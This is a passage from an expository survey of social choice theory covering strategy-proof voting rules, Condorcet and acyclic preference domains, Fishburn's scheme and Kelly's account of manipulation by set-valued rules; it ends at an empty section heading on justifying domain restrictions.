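A group that cannot rule out cycles needs a rule that covers every profile. If the rule selects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, it has no dictator and can select every alternative, so by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem someone can manipulate it. Campbell and Kelly showed in 2002 that, for every such rule, some voter can manipulate it at a profile that has a Condorcet winner. The false ballot must create a profile that has none.

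Three voters and three alternatives are enough to show how this happens. Suppose the rule selects *a* at the cycle in the second row:

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest ballots | *acb* | *bca* | *cab* | *c*, the Condorcet winner |
| Voter 1 lies | *abc* | *bca* | *cab* | *a* |

Voter 1 gets their favourite by moving *c* to the bottom, which makes *c* lose to *b*. If the rule selected *b* or *c* at the cycle instead, voter 2 or voter 3 could do the same from a different honest profile. Adding pairs of voters with opposite orderings doesn't change the majority results, so the example works for any larger odd number of voters.

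Kelly and Campbell (1998), in *Incompatibility of strategy-proofness and the Condorcet principle*, prove that even a weak version of the Condorcet principle still conflicts with strategy-proofness when the rule may select one alternative or a tie between two.

### Lotteries

Brandt, Lederer and Tausch (2023), in *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains*, study rules that assign a lottery over the alternatives to each profile. Such a rule is strategy-proof if no voter can increase their expected utility by lying, for any utility function that fits their ordering. Brandt, Lederer and Tausch also require each alternative to win with certainty at some profile.

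Gibbard showed in 1977 that only random dictatorships meet these conditions on the unrestricted domain. A random dictatorship draws a voter, with probabilities fixed in advance, and selects that voter's favourite. Brandt and colleagues prove that on the Condorcet-winner domain with an odd number of voters, the only other rules are majority rule and mixtures of it with a random dictatorship. For example, a group might toss a coin to choose between the Condorcet winner and the favourite of a randomly drawn voter. Allowing chance therefore adds only mixtures of dictatorship and majority rule, and majority rule is the only rule with no dictatorial component.

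They also prove that larger connected domains allow only random dictatorships. In a connected domain, any profile can be turned into any other by swapping neighbouring alternatives on one ballot at a time, without leaving the domain. Connectedness also requires that, if two profiles agree on which alternatives each voter ranks above *x*, some such sequence of swaps between them never moves *x*.

The reason is that the probabilities would not sum to 1. Suppose a rule gives majority rule weight *q* and random dictatorship weight 1 − *q* on the original domain, and consider an added profile with no Condorcet winner. For each alternative *x*, some *y* beats it. Let everyone who prefers *y* to *x* move *y* to the top, which makes *y* the Condorcet winner. Each voter still ranks the same alternatives above *x*, so strategy-proofness keeps the probability of *x* the same. At the new profile *x*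 is not the Condorcet winner, so it can win only through the random dictatorship. This holds for every alternative, so the probabilities at the added profile sum to only 1 − *q*. They must sum to 1, so *q* is zero.

With three voters, adding a single majority cycle to the domain is enough for this result. But the added profile must be connected to the original domain, meaning that a single voter can move between them by reporting a different ordering. Suppose three of nine voters have the ordering *abc*, three have *bca* and three have *cab*. Each majority is six to three, so no single voter can break the cycle. If this is the only profile added to the domain, majority rule remains strategy-proof whatever outcome is assigned to it.

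Groups of voters can make that move. For an odd number of voters, Brandt and colleagues show that every enlargement of the Condorcet-winner domain, connected or not, leaves only dictatorships if the rule must also be group strategy-proof. On the Condorcet-winner domain itself, the only group strategy-proof rules are majority rule and the dictatorships, whether the number of voters is odd or even. A lottery between two or more of these rules is not group strategy-proof, because all the voters may rank the same alternative second while the lottery chooses between their first and last choices. If they all agree to rank that alternative first, it wins, which helps those who mainly want to avoid their last choice.

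When the number of voters is even and only individual manipulation is ruled out, some strange lottery rules are strategy-proof. With three alternatives, for example, a group could discard one of the ballots that rank the Condorcet winner first and then follow a ballot drawn at random from the rest. This rule penalizes the Condorcet winner, but it is strategy-proof because no single voter can change which alternative is the Condorcet winner. To avoid such rules, Brandt and colleagues add a fixed ordering that serves as an extra ballot whenever a majority vote is tied. The domain of all profiles with a Condorcet winner after this tie-break allows only majority rule with the tie-break, random dictatorships and mixtures of the two. Connected enlargements of this domain again allow only random dictatorships.

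### Dasgupta and Maskin's theorem

Dasgupta and Maskin (2020), in *Strategy-Proofness, Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, and Majority Rule*, return to product domains, where each voter may have any preference from a common set. They assume infinitely many voters, so ties are negligible and there is no need to distinguish odd from even numbers of voters. Their rules choose from every possible set of candidates and must satisfy Kalai and Muller's independence of non-optimal alternatives, which requires that a winner still win when some of the losers drop out.

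Dasgupta and Maskin prove that if a rule satisfies this condition, weak Pareto, anonymity, neutrality and group strategy-proofness on some domain, and almost never produces a tie, then it is majority rule. Majority rule has all these properties exactly when the domain contains no three orderings that could form a majority cycle. This result is consistent with Moulin's theorem, because a rule such as selecting the leftmost peak is not neutral. With two candidates, that rule elects the one on the left unless everyone prefers the other.

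The proof starts with two candidates, *x* and *y*. Suppose 60% of voters prefer *x*, but *y* wins. By anonymity and neutrality, *x* must win if 60% prefer *y* instead. A third of those *y* supporters could then pretend to prefer *x*, which would raise the reported support for *x* from 40% to 60% and make *y* win. So a strategy-proof rule must follow the majority when there are two candidates. If *y* won a larger contest although a majority preferred *x* to *y*, *y* would also have to win after all the other candidates dropped out, which would contradict the two-candidate result.

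This manipulation takes a coalition of 20% of the electorate, which may be hard to organize. Dasgupta and Maskin show that arbitrarily small coalitions are enough. When the vote is almost evenly split, a tiny group can manipulate in the same way, so the majority must win close contests. It must then also win slightly less close ones, since otherwise a few of its members could switch sides to make the contest closer and win it. This step can be repeated up to a unanimous vote. With a finite electorate, strategy-proofness against individuals is sufficient for uniqueness.

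So far, coalitions may report only preferences from the domain. Dasgupta and Maskin consider this reasonable for choosing the level of a public good when citizens name only their ideal level and the median wins, because the procedure treats everyone's preferences as single-peaked. They find it unrealistic for presidential elections, where voters can rank the candidates in an unexpected order. A false report may then create a cycle. To handle this, they extend majority rule. If there is no Condorcet winner, the rule draws a winner at random from the Smith set, the smallest set of candidates who each beat everyone outside it.

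Suppose *x* is the honest Condorcet winner and a coalition's false reports create a cycle. Some alternative *y* in the Smith set must now beat or tie *x*, since otherwise *x* would still be the Condorcet winner. If everyone in the coalition preferred *y* to *x*, then *y* would also have beaten or tied *x* under honest voting, and *x* would not have been the honest Condorcet winner. So at least one coalition member prefers *x* to *y*, and the lottery might select *y*. Dasgupta and Maskin assume that this risk deters that member from taking part.

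That assumption is strong. Suppose the rule in the three-voter example above draws the winner at random when there is a cycle. Voter 1, whose ordering is *acb*, gets *c* by voting honestly and gets each alternative with probability one third by lying. If *a* is worth 10 to this voter, *c* is worth 1 and *b* is worth nothing, lying raises the expected value from 1 to 3⅔. The same is true in a large electorate if a third of the voters have each ordering and everyone in voter 1's position tells the same lie. The three honest orderings cannot form a cycle, so Dasgupta and Maskin's theorem covers this case. Under Brandt and colleagues' definition, which covers every utility function that fits the voter's ordering, voter 1's lie in the three-voter example is a successful manipulation.

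## How many orderings can be admitted without majority cycles

Dasgupta and Maskin's theorem supports majority rule on product domains whose orderings cannot form a majority cycle. Single-peaked domains have this property, but they exclude most orderings. From the 1970s, economists and mathematicians tried to find out how much larger a domain without majority cycles can be.

A set of orderings is an acyclic domain if no profile drawn from it produces a majority cycle, however many voters there are. Most authors call such a set a "Condorcet domain", but Campbell and Kelly use "the Condorcet domain" for the Condorcet-winner domain, which restricts whole profiles instead of individual orderings.

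### Value restriction

Three voters with the orderings *abc*, *bca* and *cab* produce a cycle, and so do three voters with *acb*, *cba* and *bac*. These two groups contain all six orderings of three alternatives. An acyclic domain must leave out at least one from each group, so it has at most four orderings.

There are nine ways to leave out one ordering from each group, and each bars one alternative from one position. Leaving out *cab* and *acb*, for example, means that *b* is never last. Sen's value restriction extends this to any number of alternatives by requiring that in every set of three, some alternative is never best, never in the middle or never worst. The alternative and the position may differ from one set of three to the next.

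To see why value restriction prevents cycles, suppose that majorities prefer *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a*. Any two majorities have a voter in common, so at least one voter has each of the orderings *abc*, *bca* and *cab*. Value restriction excludes at least one of these. With an odd number of voters, any longer cycle contains a cycle of three. Puppe and Slinko (2025) point out in *Condorcet Domains* that with an even number, each majority in a cycle has a margin of at least two votes, so the cycle would remain if one more ballot from the domain were added to make the number odd.

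Sen and Prasanta Pattanaik added two conditions in 1969. Limited agreement holds if everyone ranks some pair of the three alternatives the same way. Extremal restriction holds if, whenever someone ranks *x* first and *z* last, anyone who ranks *z* first ranks *x* last. These conditions matter only when voters can be indifferent, because with strict orderings neither allows anything new. Under limited agreement, if everyone ranks *x* above *y*, then *x* is never worst. Extremal restriction leaves at most one strict ordering from each of the two groups.

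### Strategy-proof rules on acyclic domains

With an odd number of voters, every profile from an acyclic domain has a Condorcet winner, so majority rule is strategy-proof by the argument for the Condorcet-winner domain. The domain is a product, so voters can tell which reports are admissible without knowing each other's ballots. With an even number of voters, a fixed extra ballot from the domain can break ties, as it does for the median.

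Puppe and Slinko (2024), in *Maximal Condorcet domains. A further progress report*, describe another strategy-proof rule. It starts from a default ordering in the domain and reverses the ranking of a pair only if every voter ranks the pair the other way. If the domain is maximal, meaning that adding any other ordering would make a majority cycle possible, the result is always an ordering in the domain, and its top alternative wins. A voter who prefers *y* to the winner *x* already gives *y* all the support they can against *x*, so lying cannot help. On the single-peaked domain, this is the median rule with all *n* − 1 phantoms at the default's peak.

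### Craven's conjecture

Kelly edited a column of unsolved problems in *Social Choice and Welfare*. In one instalment, *Craven's conjecture* (1991), he asked which constraints on sets of three alternatives leave the most orderings. John Craven had conjectured in a forthcoming textbook that the maximum for *n* alternatives is 2^(*n*−1), which is also the number of single-peaked orderings.

Craven's example with four alternatives requires that *b* is never last in any set of three that contains it, and that *d* is never last among *a*, *c* and *d*. Eight orderings remain: *abdc*, *badc*, *bcda*, *bdac*, *bdca*, *cbda*, *dbac* and *dbca*. They are not all single-peaked on one line, since no line makes both *badc* and *bcda* single-peaked. Kelly showed how to extend the example to any number of alternatives by letting each new alternative go first or second in every existing ordering, which doubles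 the number of orderings.

Kelly also proved that replacing the constraint on any one set of three alternatives cannot increase the total. If we drop the constraint on *a*, *b* and *d* in Craven's example, *adbc* and *dabc* become admissible, for a total of ten orderings. But any new constraint on *a*, *b* and *d* removes at least two of the ten. For instance, requiring that *b* is never in the middle removes *abdc*, *dbac* and *dbca*.

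This did not settle the conjecture, because changing two constraints can achieve what changing one cannot:

| Set of three | Craven's constraint | After one change | After two changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b*, *c* | *b* never last | *b* never last | *b* never last |
| *a*, *b*, *d* | *b* never last | *b* never last | *b* never last |
| *a*, *c*, *d* | *d* never last | *c* never first | *c* never first |
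| *b*, *c*, *d* | *b* never last | *b* never last | *c* never first |
| Orderings allowed | 8 | 8 | 9 |

The first change replaces *bcda* and *cbda* with *abcd* and *bacd*, so the total stays the same. The second only adds *dcba*, which brings the total to nine: *abcd*, *abdc*, *bacd*, *badc*, *bdac*, *bdca*, *dbac*, *dbca* and *dcba*.

Kelly had noted that if the conjecture failed for some number of alternatives, it would fail for every larger number, because the doubling construction still works. Nine orderings of four alternatives therefore refute it for all *n* above three.

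The conjecture had already been disproved when Kelly published it. In their book, Puppe and Slinko credit Ki Hang Kim and Fred Roush with finding an acyclic domain of nine orderings in 1980. *Improved lower bounds for the maximum size of Condorcet domains* (Karpov, Markström and colleagues, 2026) reports that Charles Johnson made the same conjecture in 1978 and disproved it with James Abello in 1984, but that Craven did not know of this work. The revived conjecture prompted Peter Fishburn to find a counterexample with five alternatives in 1992, and then a general method.

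### Fishburn's scheme and the current records

Fishburn's alternating scheme numbers the alternatives and restricts how voters may rank the middle-numbered one in each set of three. Nobody may rank it last of the three if its number is even, or first if its number is odd. Numbering *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* from 1 to 4 gives the nine orderings above.

| Alternatives | Single-peaked | Fishburn's scheme | Largest known acyclic domain |
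|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 (maximum) |
| 4 | 8 | 9 | 9 (maximum) |
| 5 | 16 | 20 | 20 (maximum) |
| 6 | 32 | 45 | 45 (maximum) |
| 7 | 64 | 100 | 100 (maximum) |
| 8 | 128 | 222 | 224 (maximum) |
| 9 | 256 | 488 | 492 |
| 10 | 512 | 1,069 | 1,104 |
| 20 | 524,288 | 2,115,186 | 3,155,366 |

Fishburn proved that the scheme is optimal for up to six alternatives, and Ádám Galambos and Victor Reiner proved it for seven. It is not optimal for eight. Leedham-Green, Markström and Riis (2023), in *The Largest Condorcet Domain on 8 Alternatives*, found a domain of 224 orderings and proved by an exhaustive supercomputer search that none is larger. Their program added constraints for one set of three alternatives at a time and abandoned any branch that could lead only to duplicates or to domains with room for more orderings.

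*Condorcet Domains of Degree at most Seven* (Akello-Egwell, Leedham-Green and colleagues, 2023) lists all maximal acyclic domains for up to seven alternatives. There are already 256,895 for six alternatives, counting domains that differ only in the names of the alternatives as one. Earlier programs generated many renamed copies of the same domain and then had to remove them. *An orderly algorithm for generation of Condorcet Domains* (Zhou and Markström, 2025) avoids this by storing lists of constraints instead of orderings and keeping one version of each list.

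Nobody has determined the maximum for nine alternatives. Karpov and colleagues set the records for nine to 25 by building large domains from smaller ones. They noticed that the largest domains tend to contain two overlapping copies of a large domain with one alternative fewer. To get from eight alternatives to nine, their method combines two eight-alternative domains that share seven alternatives and have the same constraints on them. This determines the constraints on 77 of the 84 sets of three alternatives. A program then searches for the best constraints on the remaining seven sets, each of which contains both of the alternatives that the two domains do not share.

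For larger numbers of alternatives, Fishburn had another construction. It replaces one alternative in every ordering of a domain with a block of new alternatives, which are ordered according to a second domain. The size of the resulting domain is the product of the sizes of the two. Combining the scheme's domains for eight and nine alternatives this way gives 222 × 488 = 108,336 orderings of 16 alternatives, more than the 105,884 from the scheme itself. Karpov and colleagues use their domain for 20 alternatives to deduce that the maximum grows in the long run by a factor of at least 2.198 per added alternative, compared with 2 for single-peaked domains.

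Ran Raz proved in 2000 that the maximum size of an acyclic domain grows at most exponentially with the number of alternatives. The total number of orderings grows faster, so the share that an acyclic domain can include approaches zero. With three alternatives, it can include four of the six orderings, but with eight, it can include at most 224 of 40,320.

### What size does not measure

Hervé Raynaud called a 1982 paper on this problem "The individual freedom allowed by the value restriction condition". A larger domain allows more opinions, but they may all be similar. In *Outer Diversity of Condorcet Domains*, Faliszewski, Jabrocki and colleagues (2026) measure a domain's diversity by how many swaps of neighbouring alternatives it takes, on average, to turn a random ordering into the nearest one in the domain. Fewer swaps mean greater diversity. With six alternatives, the average is about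 3.5 for Fishburn's 45 orderings, but about 2.6 for a domain of 32 orderings where every voter ranks *a* either first or last, *b* either first or last among the rest, and so on. Across all maximal acyclic domains with six alternatives, the correlation between size and diversity is only 0.345.

Large domains can also restrict which alternatives can win. In the record domains for eight to 12 alternatives, only four alternatives are ever ranked first. No other alternative can be the Condorcet winner when the number of voters is odd, because the majority ordering then satisfies every constraint that the ballots satisfy. For example, if it ranked *x* last of three alternatives, the majorities that put the other two above *x* would share a voter who also ranks *x* last. The majority ordering therefore belongs to any maximal domain that contains the ballots, so its top alternative is ranked first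 in an admissible ordering.

It is also hard to explain why voters would have the preferences in the largest domains. A left–right spectrum explains single-peaked preferences, but few features of candidates would explain why, in each set of three, voters never rank the candidate with the middle number last if that number is even, or first if it is odd. Leedham-Green and colleagues suggest thinking of the alternatives in their domain as seeded, like players in a tournament. With a suitable numbering, all but two of the 56 constraints require either that the top seed in a set of three is never ranked last or that the bottom seed is never ranked first. Each constraint sounds plausible by itself, but the seeding does not explain why voters would follow one in some sets of three and the other elsewhere.

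A group that only needs a winner does not need an acyclic domain. If an odd number of voters have preferences that are single-peaked on a tree, there is always a Condorcet winner, even though majorities may cycle among the other alternatives. When the tree has one central alternative joined to seven others, 10,080 orderings qualify, 45 times as many as in the largest acyclic domain for eight alternatives. Any of the eight can win.

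### What distinguishes single-peaked domains

Clemens Puppe showed in 2018 that a maximal acyclic domain consists of all the single-peaked orderings on some line if and only if it has three properties. It is connected, meaning that swaps of neighbouring alternatives lead from any ordering to any other without leaving the domain. It is minimally rich, so every alternative is someone's possible favourite. And it contains two orderings that are exact opposites. With four alternatives, other domains lack one property each:

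| Domain | Orderings | Connected | Minimally rich | Contains opposites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-peaked | 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fishburn's scheme | 9 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Craven's example | 8 | Yes | Yes | No |
| *a* first or last, then *b* first or last among the rest | 8 | No | Yes | Yes |

To see why the three properties are sufficient, we can arrange the alternatives on a line in the order of one of the two opposite orderings. For any three alternatives *x*, *y* and *z* in that order, the domain contains both the rankings *xyz* and *zyx*. Connectedness requires a path of swaps between them, through either *yxz* and *yzx* or *xzy* and *zxy*. The domain cannot contain any other ranking of the three, because four is the limit. Minimal richness excludes the second path, since *y* would never be first. So *y* is never last, as single-peakedness requires. This is true of every set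 of three, and since the domain is maximal, it contains all the single-peaked orderings.

*Equivalence of Connected and Peak-Pit Maximal Condorcet Domains* (2025) proves a conjecture from Puppe and Slinko's survey that a maximal acyclic domain is connected exactly when every set of three alternatives includes one that is never ranked first among the three or one that is never ranked last among them. This makes connectedness easy to check.

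Arkadii Slinko proved in 2019 that without the requirement of opposite orderings, the domains that qualify are the maximal ones in which every set of three alternatives includes one that is never ranked last of the three, as in Craven's example. These domains all have 2^(*n*−1) orderings. A connected maximal acyclic domain can therefore be larger than the single-peaked domain only if it has an alternative that none of its orderings rank first. Under majority rule with an odd number of voters, that alternative can never win.

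## Kelly's account of manipulation when the outcome is a set

One can deal with majority cycles by restricting the domain, or by admitting every profile and letting the rule return a tie. When three voters have the orderings *abc*, *bca* and *cab*, the three alternatives are in symmetric positions, so no anonymous and neutral rule can choose a single winner. Kelly (1977), in *Strategy-Proofness and Social Choice Functions without Singlevaluedness*, called the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem's assumption of a single winner unreasonable.

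A set-valued rule returns one or more alternatives, and a later step, such as a coin toss or a chairman's decision, picks one of them. Whether a voter gains by lying then depends on how the voter compares sets, which the voter's ranking of the alternatives does not fully determine.

### Kelly's comparison

Under Kelly's comparison, a voter prefers the set *X* to the set *Y* if everything in *X* is at least as good as everything in *Y*, and something in *X* is strictly better than something in *Y*. A voter with the ordering *abc* prefers {*a*} to {*a*, *b*} and {*a*, *b*} to {*b*, *c*}. But {*a*, *c*} and {*b*} are not comparable, because *a* is better than *b* and *c* is worse. If a voter's ordering has no ties, two different sets are comparable only if they share at most one alternative.

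Brandt, Saile and Stricker (2018), in *Voting with Ties*, explain that this comparison suits voters who know nothing about how ties will be broken, as well as voters who expect a lottery but don't know its probabilities.

A rule passes Kelly's test if no voter can obtain a set they prefer in this sense by misreporting. The test is weak because so few sets are comparable, but many familiar rules still fail it. Suppose two voters rank *a* first, two rank *b* first, and the fifth has the ordering *cba*. Plurality rule returns {*a*, *b*}. If the fifth voter votes for *b*, it returns {*b*}, which that voter prefers. The Borda count also fails, because voter 4 in the five-voter example at the start turned a win for *b* into a tie between *a* and *b*, which voter 4 prefers in this sense.

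The top cycle, which returns the Smith set, fares better. In the earlier example of a lie that creates a majority cycle, voter 1 had the ordering *acb* and *c* was the Condorcet winner. After the lie, the top cycle returns {*a*, *b*, *c*}. Because voter 1 ranks *b* below *c*, the lie is not a manipulation under Kelly's test, even though voter 1 may gain from it on average.

### The theorem of 1977

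Kelly and Barberà independently proved in 1977 that every non-trivial set-valued rule fails the test if its choices satisfy a consistency condition (recounted in Brandt, 2015, *Set-monotonicity implies Kelly-strategyproofness*). The condition requires a social preference relation such that, from every feasible set, the rule chooses exactly the alternatives to which society prefers no other in that set. Strict social preference must be transitive, but social indifference need not be.

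"Non-trivial" has to exclude more than dictatorships here. Suppose society prefers *x* to *y* only when *x* Pareto-dominates *y*. This relation meets the condition, and the resulting rule returns all the Pareto-efficient alternatives. The rule has no dictator and passes Kelly's test, but every voter has a kind of veto, because the rule can never exclude an alternative that someone ranks alone at the top.

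The top cycle violates the consistency condition. When *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *c* and *c* beats *a*, it chooses the majority winner from each pair. The social relation would therefore have to be cyclic, and no alternative could be chosen from all three. Kelly suggested reading the theorem as "part of a critique" of such conditions instead of as proof that reasonable rules are impossible. Kelly and Barberà both left open what happens without these conditions.

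The name "Kelly's conjecture" comes from the title of a later paper, Kim and Roush (1989). Aswal and colleagues cite that paper for a theorem closely related to their own reduction from *n* voters to two, not for the conjecture itself.

### Strict preferences

Brandt answered the open question for voters with strict orderings by proving that every set-monotonic rule on the unrestricted domain of such orderings is strategy-proof in Kelly's sense. A rule is set-monotonic if its outcome stays the same whenever a voter lowers an unchosen alternative in their ranking.

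Suppose a voter gets the set *X* by voting honestly and a preferred set *Y* by lying. Let *m* be the worst alternative in *Y* according to the voter's true ordering. Everything in *X* is then either *m* or worse than *m*. Now consider a third ballot that ranks *m* and everything the voter truly prefers to *m* at the top, in the order of the false ballot, and the rest below them, in the true order.

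1. Going from the honest ballot to the third one rearranges only the upper part. The only member of *X* that can be there is *m*, which was at the bottom of that part and can only rise. So only alternatives outside *X* lose ground, and the outcome is still *X*.
2. Going from the false ballot to the third one keeps the order of the upper part, which contains all of *Y*, and moves everything else below it. So only alternatives outside *Y* lose ground, and the outcome is still *Y*.

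The third ballot cannot produce both outcomes. The same argument shows that no group can gain by lying together.

The top cycle is set-monotonic, and so are some more selective rules, such as the bipartisan set. This rule is based on a game in which two parties each nominate an alternative and the majority's preferred nominee wins. If the number of voters is odd, the game has a unique equilibrium in which the parties randomize, and the bipartisan set contains the alternatives they might nominate. Like the top cycle, it contains only the Condorcet winner when there is one.

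Brandt's theorem also covers some restricted domains. They must contain, along with any two orderings, every ordering that agrees with both wherever they agree with each other. The single-peaked domain does not meet this condition, because it contains two opposite orderings but not everything else. A rule that passes on the unrestricted domain still passes on any smaller product domain. But a rule that is defined only on the smaller domain may be set-monotonic and still fail. Brandt gives an example with one voter and three admissible orderings:

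| Ballot | Outcome |
|---|---|
| *abcd* | {*c*} |
| *abdc* | {*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*} |
| *badc* | {*b*} |

A voter with the first ordering gains by submitting the third. The proof fails because it needs to construct the ballot *bacd*, which is not in the domain.

A rule can easily pass the test if it excludes few alternatives. With ten alternatives, any rule that always returns at least seven passes, even if it responds perversely to the ballots, because any two of its outcomes share too many alternatives to be comparable.

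The positive results also depend on what voters know. If they know that a chairman with a fixed but unknown strict ordering will break ties, they can compare more sets. Suppose two voters are both indifferent between *b* and *c*, but voter 1 likes *a* best and voter 2 likes it least. The rule that returns every Pareto-efficient alternative selects all three. If voter 1 claims to prefer *b* to *c*, then *b* dominates *c* and the outcome is {*a*, *b*}. Kelly's comparison does not rank {*a*, *b*} against {*a*, *b*, *c*}. But a voter 1 who knows about the chairman prefers {*a*, *b*}, because a chairman with the ordering *cab* would now pick *a* instead of *c*, and under any other ordering voter 1 would be just as well off as before.

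### Voters who are indifferent

The majority-based rules fail even Kelly's weak test once voters may be indifferent between alternatives. Brandt proves that every rule that returns only the Condorcet winner whenever there is one then fails it, given at least three alternatives and enough voters. With three alternatives, nine voters are enough:

| Voters | Preferences |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | *b* and *c* tied, then *a* |
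| 3 and 4 | *a* and *c* tied, then *b* |
| 5 and 6 | *a* and *b* tied, then *c* |
| 7 | *cab* |
| 8 | *abc* |
| 9 | *bca* |

The outcome cannot be empty, so suppose it includes *b*. Let voter 3 report *acb*. If this removes *b* from the outcome, voter 3 gains, because only that voter's favourites remain. If *b* stays, let voter 4 report *acb* too. Now *a* beats *b* by four votes to three and *c* by five to four, so *a* is the only winner and voter 4 gains. The profile is symmetric, so the same argument works if the outcome includes *a* or *c*.

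The rule that returns all Pareto-efficient alternatives cannot be manipulated in Kelly's sense, as Allan Feldman showed in 1979. Its outcome always includes at least one of each voter's favourites, so a voter could gain by lying only if the honest outcome included some less-liked *x* and the new outcome contained only favourites. Some favourite *y* would then have to dominate *x* at the false profile. But the other voters' ballots are the same at both profiles, and the liar truly prefers *y* to *x*, so *y* would also dominate *x* at the honest profile, and the rule would not have returned *x*.

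Brandt, Saile and Stricker prove that no Pareto-efficient rule that uses only the majority margins between pairs of alternatives passes Kelly's test. If voters know that an unknown chairman or a fair lottery will break ties, no anonymous and Pareto-efficient rule is strategy-proof. Even with three voters and three alternatives, there are about 3.3 × 10³⁸⁴ anonymous set-valued rules, so the researchers translated the conditions into logical formulas and used a program to show that no rule satisfies them all. Their main proof, which they extracted from the program's output, compares 21 profiles, and no proof of this kind can use fewer than 19.

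### How indecisive the surviving rules must be

In *On the Indecisiveness of Kelly-Strategyproof Social Choice Functions*, Brandt, Bullinger and Lederer consider three large classes of rules and show that rules that remain Kelly-strategyproof when voters may be indifferent typically exclude few alternatives, as the Pareto rule does.

The first class uses only how many voters place each alternative at each rank, as plurality rule does. With at least four alternatives and three voters, no Pareto-efficient rule in this class passes Kelly's test. Part of the proof compares three profiles, where braces mark ties:

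| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First profile | {*a*, *b*}, {*c*, *d*} | {*c*, *d*}, {*a*, *b*} | *a*, {*b*, *c*, *d*} |
| Second profile | {*a*, *c*}, {*b*, *d*} | {*b*, *d*}, {*a*, *c*} | *a*, {*b*, *c*, *d*} |
| Third profile | {*a*, *d*}, {*b*, *c*} | {*b*, *c*}, {*a*, *d*} | *a*, {*b*, *c*, *d*} |

Each alternative holds the same ranks in all three profiles, so the outcome must be the same. Since *a* dominates *b* in the first profile, *c* in the second and *d* in the third, the outcome contains only *a*, which is not one of voter 2's favourites. The rest of the proof shows that a rule in this class that passes the test must always return at least one favourite of every voter, which contradicts this outcome.

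Rules in the second class use only the number of voters who prefer *x* to *y*, for each pair of alternatives *x* and *y*. The Pareto rule belongs to this class. Any Pareto-efficient rule in the class that passes Kelly's test must return at least one favourite of every voter. If 99 voters rank *a* first and the hundredth ranks *b* first, the outcome must include both *a* and *b*.

The third class contains every rule under which each alternative is the only winner at some profile. If such a rule passes the test, then at some profile it returns an alternative that loses to every other by majority vote. This result requires neither anonymity nor neutrality.

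Brandt and colleagues note that voters cannot manipulate the majority-based rules that are strategyproof for strict orderings by abstaining, even when voters are indifferent between some alternatives.

### Choosing a limited number of alternatives

Sometimes a group wants several winners, as when a jury sends a few pianists to the final or a hospital committee chooses four of 25 patients for transplants. Campbell and Kelly, in *A leximin characterization of strategy-proof and non-resolute social choice procedures*, point out that the committee could hardly rank all 12,650 possible sets of four, so a rule should require only a ranking of the individual patients.

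An alternative to Kelly's account assumes that voters compare sets by leximin, which first compares the worst members of the two sets. If these are the same, it ignores them and compares the next-worst, and so on. If one set runs out first, the other is better. Unlike Kelly's comparison, leximin ranks every pair of sets, so it creates more opportunities to manipulate. For example, when three voters have the preferences *abc*, *bca* and *cab*, the top cycle returns all three alternatives. Voter 1 can make *b* the only winner by reporting *bac*. Leximin counts this as a gain because *b* is better than *c*, while Kelly's comparison does not because the voter gives up the chance of *a*.

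Campbell and Kelly study rules with strict orderings under which every set of the smallest permitted size can win. They find that strategy-proofness leaves very little:

- If the rule always returns exactly *k* alternatives, it returns the top *k* of one particular voter.
- If it returns between one and *k* alternatives, it returns the peaks of *k* particular voters.
- If the minimum is more than one and the maximum is larger still, no strategy-proof rule exists.

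So one committee member must choose all four patients, and a jury that wants either two or three finalists has no strategy-proof rule. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not imply these results, because preferences over sets are restricted. Someone who ranks *w*, *x*, *y* and *z* in that order cannot sensibly prefer {*y*, *z*} to {*w*, *x*}.

### A compromise between two ends

When all voters have single-dipped preferences, a unanimous and strategy-proof rule with one winner must choose an end of the line. Basu Mallik and colleagues ask what changes when the outcome can be a set. Their comparison ranks more pairs of sets than Kelly's. Under it, replacing a member of a set with a better alternative improves the set, so a voter with the ordering *abcd* prefers {*a*, *c*} to {*b*, *c*}. But {*a*, *d*} and {*b*, *c*} are not comparable.

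The rule must return only alternatives that some voter ranks first, so the possible outcomes are one end, the other end, or both. Every voter ranks the outcome with both ends between the other two. An anonymous rule is strategy-proof exactly when it uses two thresholds. With nine voters and thresholds of four and six, the outcome is the western end if at most three voters favour the east, both ends if four or five do, and the eastern end if six or more do. These rules are also group strategy-proof, and they need only the assumption that every voter's peak is at one of the ends.

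If the outcome must instead be a fixed-length stretch of the line, a stretch in the middle can sometimes win without giving anyone a reason to lie. This is possible because a voter whose dip is in the interior may be unable to compare the two extreme stretches. If voters can compare every pair of stretches and their preferences over stretches are also single-dipped, only the two extreme stretches can win.

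### Lotteries and random dictatorship

A rule can also return a lottery, but Gibbard proved in 1977 that on the unrestricted domain, only random dictatorships are both unanimous and strategy-proof. A random dictatorship is anonymous if every voter is equally likely to be drawn, but it never selects a compromise. In Chatterji's (2018) example, two voters have different favourites and the same second choice, which has no chance of winning.

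On the single-peaked domain, lotteries can produce compromises. Suppose two voters have peaks at 2 and 8, and the group adds a randomly drawn phantom ballot and takes the median of the three. If the phantom is at 5, so is the outcome. Neither voter can gain by lying, because the median rule is strategy-proof for every position of the phantom.

A random dictatorship domain is one on which every unanimous and strategy-proof lottery rule is a random dictatorship. Every such domain is also dictatorial, because a rule without chance is a special case of a lottery rule. *Random dictatorship domains* (Chatterji, Sen and Zeng, 2014) shows that the converse is false by constructing dictatorial domains with anonymous, unanimous and strategy-proof lottery rules that are not random dictatorships. The result extends to elections where some outcomes are infeasible. The linked condition guarantees dictatorship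 for rules without chance, but it has to be strengthened substantially to guarantee random dictatorship.

Hybrid preferences combine both patterns. Chatterji, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Fixed Ballot Rules and Hybrid Domains*, find that the unanimous and strategy-proof lottery rules on these domains belong to a family that generalizes medians with random phantoms. In the earlier railway example, residents of the two suburbs can compromise on a station between their homes. But when everyone prefers the three city stations to the others, Gibbard's theorem applies to those three, and only a random dictatorship can choose among them.

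## How domain restrictions are justified

All the theorems so far assume that preferences belong to a certain domain. Anyone who applies them to an actual town, club or election needs a reason to believe that assumption holds there. Researchers appeal to the nature of the alternatives, to a shared outlook among voters and to evidence from ballots. Sometimes they choose a restriction because it makes a theorem true, but that is not evidence that voters' preferences satisfy it.

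### Opposite burdens of proof

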